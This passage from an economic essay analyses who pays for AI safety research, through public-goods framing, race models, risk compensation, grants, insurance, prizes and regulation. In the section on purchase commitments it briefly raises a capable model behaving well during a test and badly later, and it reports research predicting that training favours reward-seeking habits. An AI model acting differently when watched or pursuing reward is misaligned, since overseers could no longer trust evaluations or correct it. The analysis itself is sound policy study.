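Other knowledge is useful only with the model it came from. Anthropic's probe reads the internal calculations of Claude, which differ from those of any other model. A competitor can copy the idea, but it has to build a probe for its own model and collect its own examples of attacks. A company that only has access to another company's model over the internet usually cannot see that model's internal calculations. The published design is like a better way of sawing silicon, which any manufacturer can use, but the finished probe is like an installer's knowledge of the local permit office.

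### One careless developer

A careless AI developer can come close to undoing the protection that other developers' safeguards provide, whereas a country that refused to buy solar panels did not undo the emissions cuts from other countries' panels. Suppose four companies block 95 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and a fifth, with an equally capable model, blocks none. An attacker who can choose will use the fifth company's model, so the other four companies' safeguards provide little protection against that attacker.

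People other than the original developer can also be careless. When a company lets others download its model, they can retrain it. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that these users may remove the model's safety training without meaning to, since teaching a model to solve maths problems was enough to do so.

Some risks do not depend on the least careful developer. A chatbot that gives safer medical advice helps its own users whatever other companies do. But where the least careful developer determines the danger, lowering the cost of a safety technique is worth more than it first appears, because that developer is the most likely to reject a tax of 24 percent but might accept one of 1 percent. A developer that does not want its model to refuse requests would not adopt even a free technique that makes it do so.

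### AI safety as a global public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and 14 colleagues from Oxford University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions examined whether AI safety fits the idea of a global public good. They found that knowledge about safety fits best, because many developers can use the same finding at once and it is hard to keep secret for long. Computing power, money and skilled researchers fit less well. A processor running a safety test, for example, cannot do anything else at the same time. The researchers expect companies to do too little safety work, because each developer bears the whole cost of its work but shares the benefit with others.

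They apply three of Barrett's kinds of global public good. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should) would be a single best effort. Common standards for testing need contributions from many countries, and basic safeguards have to exist wherever anyone develops or uses AI. AI Impacts (2016) had treated the technical problem as a single best effort, and the restraint needed to avoid a race between governments as a separate, harder problem.

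Blomquist and colleagues do not all agree with every point in the paper, and much of it concerns how the label could mislead. They worry that the handful of companies and governments building the most advanced systems may feel less pressure to act if safety becomes everybody's job. This objection is convincing, and the solar case helps explain why. Cheaper panels and avoided emissions were separate public goods, and so are a published safety method and a developer's decision to use it. It makes sense for many countries to share the cost of the method, but a developer whose model endangers other people is more like a polluter, and governments normally make polluters clean up at their own expense.

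The label could also discourage private research, because companies may invest less in safety if everyone expects them to give away the results. This seems most likely for techniques that bring in no customers. Anthropic published its work on classifiers, but one company's choice is weak evidence of what others would do under pressure to share.

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability paradox" for the problem that safety work can make AI systems more powerful. They think developers can separate some safety work, such as monitoring for harmful content, incident reporting and ways to shut a system down, from capabilities. Research on alignment and reliability is harder to separate. Governments may refuse to share methods that could help a rival, and companies can engage in "safety-washing", presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work. Separable techniques can also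 come from research that is harder to separate. Anthropic's cheapest form of monitoring came out of interpretability research, which Blomquist and colleagues give as an example of work that could enable riskier uses of AI.

Poorer countries may have their own reasons to distrust the label. Few of them build advanced AI, but safety rules written elsewhere could slow their access to it. Similar complaints in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries agreed to do more.

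Blomquist and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that safety measures, once in place, naturally protect people beyond the company or country that created them. That is true of knowledge, but a classifier that guards Claude doesn't protect people from another company's model.

For methods too sensitive to publish, they suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only some of the details. Economists would call such a method a club good, because all members can use it and outsiders cannot. Japanese solar manufacturers tried something similar by limiting exports of their machines, but it failed because Chinese companies could buy German ones. A club for safety methods would likewise last only until an outside laboratory published the same idea.

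## Who would pay to make AI safety techniques cheap

Suppose a new safety technique would cost $100 million to develop and would then avoid $2 billion of expected harm worldwide. Anyone who would otherwise bear more than 5 percent of that harm gains by paying the full cost alone. An AI company that would bear 3 percent gains only $60 million from the technique, so it doesn't pay, because it would lose $40 million by doing so. A government whose country would bear 20 percent gains $400 million, so it pays and comes out $300 million ahead.

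The $2 billion figure depends on developers using the technique once it exists. If most of them ignore it and it prevents only $500 million of harm, the government just breaks even. So before paying for a technique, a government has to consider who will adopt it.

### What a company gains by paying

The company's gain depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself and on how the technique affects its market position.

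| Factor | Effect on the company's gain |
|---|---|
| Liability | Raises it, because victims can make the company pay |
| Customers | Raise it, if they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one |
| Regulation | Raises it, because the company avoids fines and bans |
| Reputation | Raises it, because an accident drives away customers and staff |
| Harm from a rival's accident | Raises it, if the public blames the whole industry and rivals adopt the technique |
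| Limited liability | Lowers it, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for the rest of the damage |
| Competition | Lowers it, because time and computing spent on safety can cost the company its lead |
| Rivals' use of the result | Lowers it, because rivals get the technique without paying for it |

Customers have little influence when they cannot judge what they are buying. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI systems with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot check for themselves. Consumers can wait to see which systems cause accidents, but waiting does not help if the first accident is a catastrophe. Many victims are not customers. A court may buy a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial, but the defendants suffer from its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies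 have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

Limited liability matters most for the worst accidents. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $500 million. Even if courts always held it responsible, it would bear 5 percent of the harm.

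Competition can also make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety work saves every agency money but it recovers only part of those savings in the fees it negotiates. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result covers the kind of harm that markets handle best.

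### Careful companies and careless rivals

Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argue that competition can make companies less careful than they themselves would like to be. They describe this as a choice between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and defecting. With invented payoffs for one company, the choice looks like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
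|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 9 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful pays if

10p + 2(1 - p) > 9p + 5(1 - p)

which holds when p is above 75 percent. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is p itself. The other four are changes to the payoffs: more to gain when both companies are careful, less to lose by being careful alone, less to gain by being careless alone, and more to lose when both are careless. If fines reduce the payoff from being careless alone from 9 to 7, a company needs to be only 50 percent sure of its rival. If capturing the whole market raises that payoff to 12, no amount of trust is enough.

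A cheap safety technique changes these numbers too, because a company that is careful alone gives up less. If that company's payoff rises from 2 to 4, the trust it needs again falls from 75 to 50 percent. Making safety cheap can therefore help companies cooperate even if it does not pay for itself.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They cite American nuclear power as an industry that polices itself well. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, has a worse record. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government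 regulator that can punish plants.

The argument depends on there being an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not believe this is true. Drug companies also race one another, but regulators and courts keep them from cutting back too far on safety.

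### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have some enmity, e, towards each other, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

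Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

When there are two teams, and e and µ both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. At the original level of enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, because a team takes more chances when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

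In the experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is a weak guide to decisions at large companies, but the result fits the worry that developers trying to catch up have the most reason to reject a safety tax.

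Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why laboratories race. Each one counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each hopes to win the market. In the model, a laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N - 1)π

V is the resulting fall in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent. If an agreement bound all three, the right-hand side would be only 0.25 percent, because a shared delay does not change who wins.

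Gan's laboratories therefore rush from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than estimates. The comparisons between policies are more useful. On these assumptions, liability alone would leave much of the problem in place. If each laboratory had to count all the danger its research creates for the others, as a very strict liability law might ensure, the risk would fall to 33 percent. If speed no longer helped anyone win the market, the risk would fall to 12 percent.

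### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a technique that halves the head start a team gives up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling µ. It lowers the two teams' risk of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

Robert Trager and colleagues found in a 2022 working paper that better safety techniques may not make AI safer if developers respond by building more capable systems. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned the paper into an interactive model. In Trager and colleagues' model, developers can accept more risk to get a more capable system. Suppose a developer is willing to accept a 2 percent risk of a serious accident, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of capability. If the developer releases the system it had planned, the risk falls to 1 percent. But competition gives it a reason to build a more capable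 system, until the risk is back at 2 percent. Economists call this risk compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that seat belts and cycle helmets usually keep some of their benefit despite risk compensation, but a race between developers can eliminate the benefit of a safety technique.

The exception is a developer that has already made its system as capable as it can. It can't respond to a safety improvement by adding capability, so any improvement makes its system safer. A modest improvement may therefore do the most good among reckless developers, since developers that were limiting capability for safety's sake may respond by limiting it less. A large enough improvement makes their systems safer too, because they eventually reach the limit of what they can build. In the model, cheaper safety can even raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that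 Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

The two models differ in what a developer can do with the saving. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability, so cheaper safety only makes cutting corners less rewarding. Trager and colleagues let developers spend the saving on a stronger system. Real developers have that option, so some risk compensation seems likely. Gan estimates its size. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept their old pace, but it falls only to 66 percent because they speed up. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

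Taking a third off the $2 billion in the invented case leaves about $1.3 billion. The government's 20 percent of that is about $270 million, so it should still pay. The government would lose money only if risk compensation cancelled more than three-quarters of the benefit.

Paying a developer is different from paying for a technique. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when a government makes computing cheaper. Their developers divide computing between performance and safety:

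performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(-θ)

Safety here means the odds against a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β measure how much extra computing helps, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as systems become more capable. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5 and the odds are 9 to 1, which means a 10 percent risk. If a developer doubles its computing for both safety and capability, the odds change by a factor of 2^(0.5 - 0.75), or 0.84, and the risk rises to almost 12 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling lowers the risk to about 8.5 percent.

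Subsidizing one careful developer can also reduce safety. A small subsidy may only bring that developer level with its rivals and intensify the race, while a large enough one leaves the rivals unable to compete, so the developer can be safe without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its competitors often makes everyone less safe. A government can avoid choosing a winner by funding research and publishing the results, but it then has to rely on developers to use them.

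### Who pays now

Britain's AI Security Institute runs one of the larger public funds for this research. The UK government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, described it as a £15 million fund. By February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and several charities also support the project. Researchers receive between £50,000 and £1 million each, and can get computing power and advice from the institute's staff.

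The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other grants. The institute earlier ran a smaller Challenge Fund, which advertised grants of £50,000 to £200,000 (UK government, 2025). Researchers who depend on these grants cannot be sure of next year's, so they lack the twenty years of certainty that a feed-in tariff gave solar investors.

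Britain produces about 3 percent of the world's output. If it would also bear about 3 percent of the harm from AI, it has the same stake as the company in the invented case and should not pay $100 million for that technique. The £27 million is easier to justify. Even if Britain had paid all of it, it would recover its money if the research prevented only £900 million of expected harm worldwide. Ministers also want the country to be a world leader in AI research, much as German ministers wanted a solar industry.

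Larger sums go to protecting Britain itself. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that a plan from October 2026 includes £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. Defending British networks mostly benefits Britain, so a government has reason to pay for it even if it doesn't care about foreigners.

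Other governments pay too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar institutes in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024.

Among charities, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside about $40 million in February 2025 for technical research on AI safety. Companies have pooled some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund started with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. Together with the Alignment Project, these funds total less than $100 million, spread over several years and dozens of projects. Developers probably spend much more on their own safety research, but they do not publish comparable figures.

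AI companies do give away some of the results of their safety work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave, and OpenAI released two free models that check text against a safety policy written by the user. Competitors also work together. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread while a model learns by trial and error. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours habits that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Any developer can use that prediction, and no customer would pay extra for it, so this is the kind of work a company has least reason to fund alone.

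### Whether other developers use what is released

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety charities around the world have adopted the British institute's testing tools. AI developers also use safety work done by others. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with Cybench, a set of tasks that Stanford researchers put online. Meta trained its downloadable Llama 3 models with direct preference optimisation, a method also developed at Stanford. In its 2025 *Nature* article on R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported results on six public safety tests, one of which used harmful prompts that Anthropic had released.

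These examples show that published tests and training methods reach competitors, including makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The examples do not show that the models became much safer, because a developer can run a test and release the model regardless of the result. Tests and training data are cheap to adopt, but monitoring is harder to pass on. DeepSeek screens conversations on its own service, but people who download its model can run it without screening.

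The gap between these models and the best closed ones is small. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A company that keeps criminals from using its model for hacking may therefore delay them by only a few months, until they can download a similar one. Defenders can use those months to repair software, but a safeguard that open-weight developers could build into their models and users could not easily remove would help far more.

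### Joint funds

If five companies would each bear 3 percent of the harm in the invented case, the technique would gain them $60 million each, or $300 million in total. Splitting its $100 million cost equally would leave each with a net gain of $40 million. But a company that stayed out while the other four paid would gain the full $60 million. The four would still go ahead at $25 million each, and even two companies could fund the technique at $50 million each, for a net gain of $10 million each. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others form the fund.

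A legal duty to take part would solve this, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests creating one through compulsory insurance. If AI companies had to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect jointly own a safety research fund. The insurer would want research that lowers its payouts, and no member could avoid paying its share. But the insurer would gain little from preventing a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, because it would not bear the claims it could not pay. Limited liability causes the same problem for the companies. The paper also argues that public grants are essential, because safety research costs a lot before it produces anything and its results spread easily.

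### Purchase commitments and prizes

A purchase commitment suits a technique that buyers can test. Governments and companies could speed up work on monitoring by promising $120 million for a monitor that adds less than 1 percent to computing costs, blocks almost no harmless requests and resists outside attackers for six months. But attackers learn, so the buyers would have to hold back part of the money until the monitor had proved durable. Alignment has no test that both buyers and sellers would accept, because a capable model might behave well during the test and badly later. Basic research on alignment would therefore still need grants.

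Prizes have the same limits and are usually smaller. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, used money from Schmidt Sciences to award $250,000 to researchers who had built new safety tests. One winner, Cybench, had been published before it won, so the prize rewarded useful work but did not fund it. A prize can cover a few months of a small team's time, but a team that needs $100 million to start cannot borrow that money against the chance of winning.

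### Legal requirements

A law can change the company's calculation directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If the technique reduced the company's chance of such a fine by 10 percentage points, the company would gain another $60 million, for a total of $120 million, and would pay for the technique on its own. California's law of September 2025, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, would hardly affect the decision because its maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

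Requirements also create buyers, which research grants cannot do. If 20 developers had to meet a standard and each would pay $10 million for a technique that met it, a specialist company could spend $100 million developing the technique and make a profit. This demand is the closest AI equivalent to the demand that Germany's tariff created, except that developers and their customers, rather than electricity users, would pay.

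Requiring laboratories to spend more on safety may not be the most effective law. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the laboratories also race faster. With a common limit on speed, the risk is 6 percent.

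Strict rules have drawbacks. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards increase spending on safety but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) warns that very effective punishments can suppress fast development even where the risk is low and the public would benefit from speed. Askell and colleagues note that developers can also move abroad, so one country's rules may push the work elsewhere. A requirement is easier to defend once there is a cheap technique for meeting it. Paying for research first and requiring the resulting technique later would therefore make sense, if the government can wait.

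### Whether existing motives are enough

There is a good case that companies will pay for much of this work anyway. Many safety techniques cost far less than $100 million, and in the invented case a company with a 3 percent share would pay for any technique that cost less than $60 million. If a technique prevented a large enough disaster, even a small share of the benefit would cover its cost. Companies also have commercial reasons to pay. Business customers do not want a chatbot that insults people or leaks their data, and training on human feedback spread because it made products better. Many people at these companies also worry about the risks, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up time when no law requires it.

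Those motives weaken as accidents become larger and rarer. Companies learn from customers' complaints, but customers can't complain about a disaster that has not happened yet, and bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose. Any delay may also help a company's rivals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that even the British institute depends on goodwill, because it cannot make companies hand over their models for testing.

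The race models do not settle the matter, because their payoffs are assumed and nobody has measured what share of the harm a real company expects to bear. But both the models and the solar case suggest that companies will probably pay for safety that their customers notice. Companies are much less likely to pay enough for research that mainly protects strangers from rare disasters, or for making such methods cheap enough for their least careful competitor to use.

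A government with a large stake could pay for that research on its own. The United States, with about a quarter of the world's output, is closest to the government in the invented case. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act as a "privileged group" in Olson's sense, for example by setting safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. They warn, however, that acting without coordination could also speed up the race. To get the full benefit, the United States would have to let Chinese developers use the results, but Congress has been reluctant to pay for things that help Chinese competitors.
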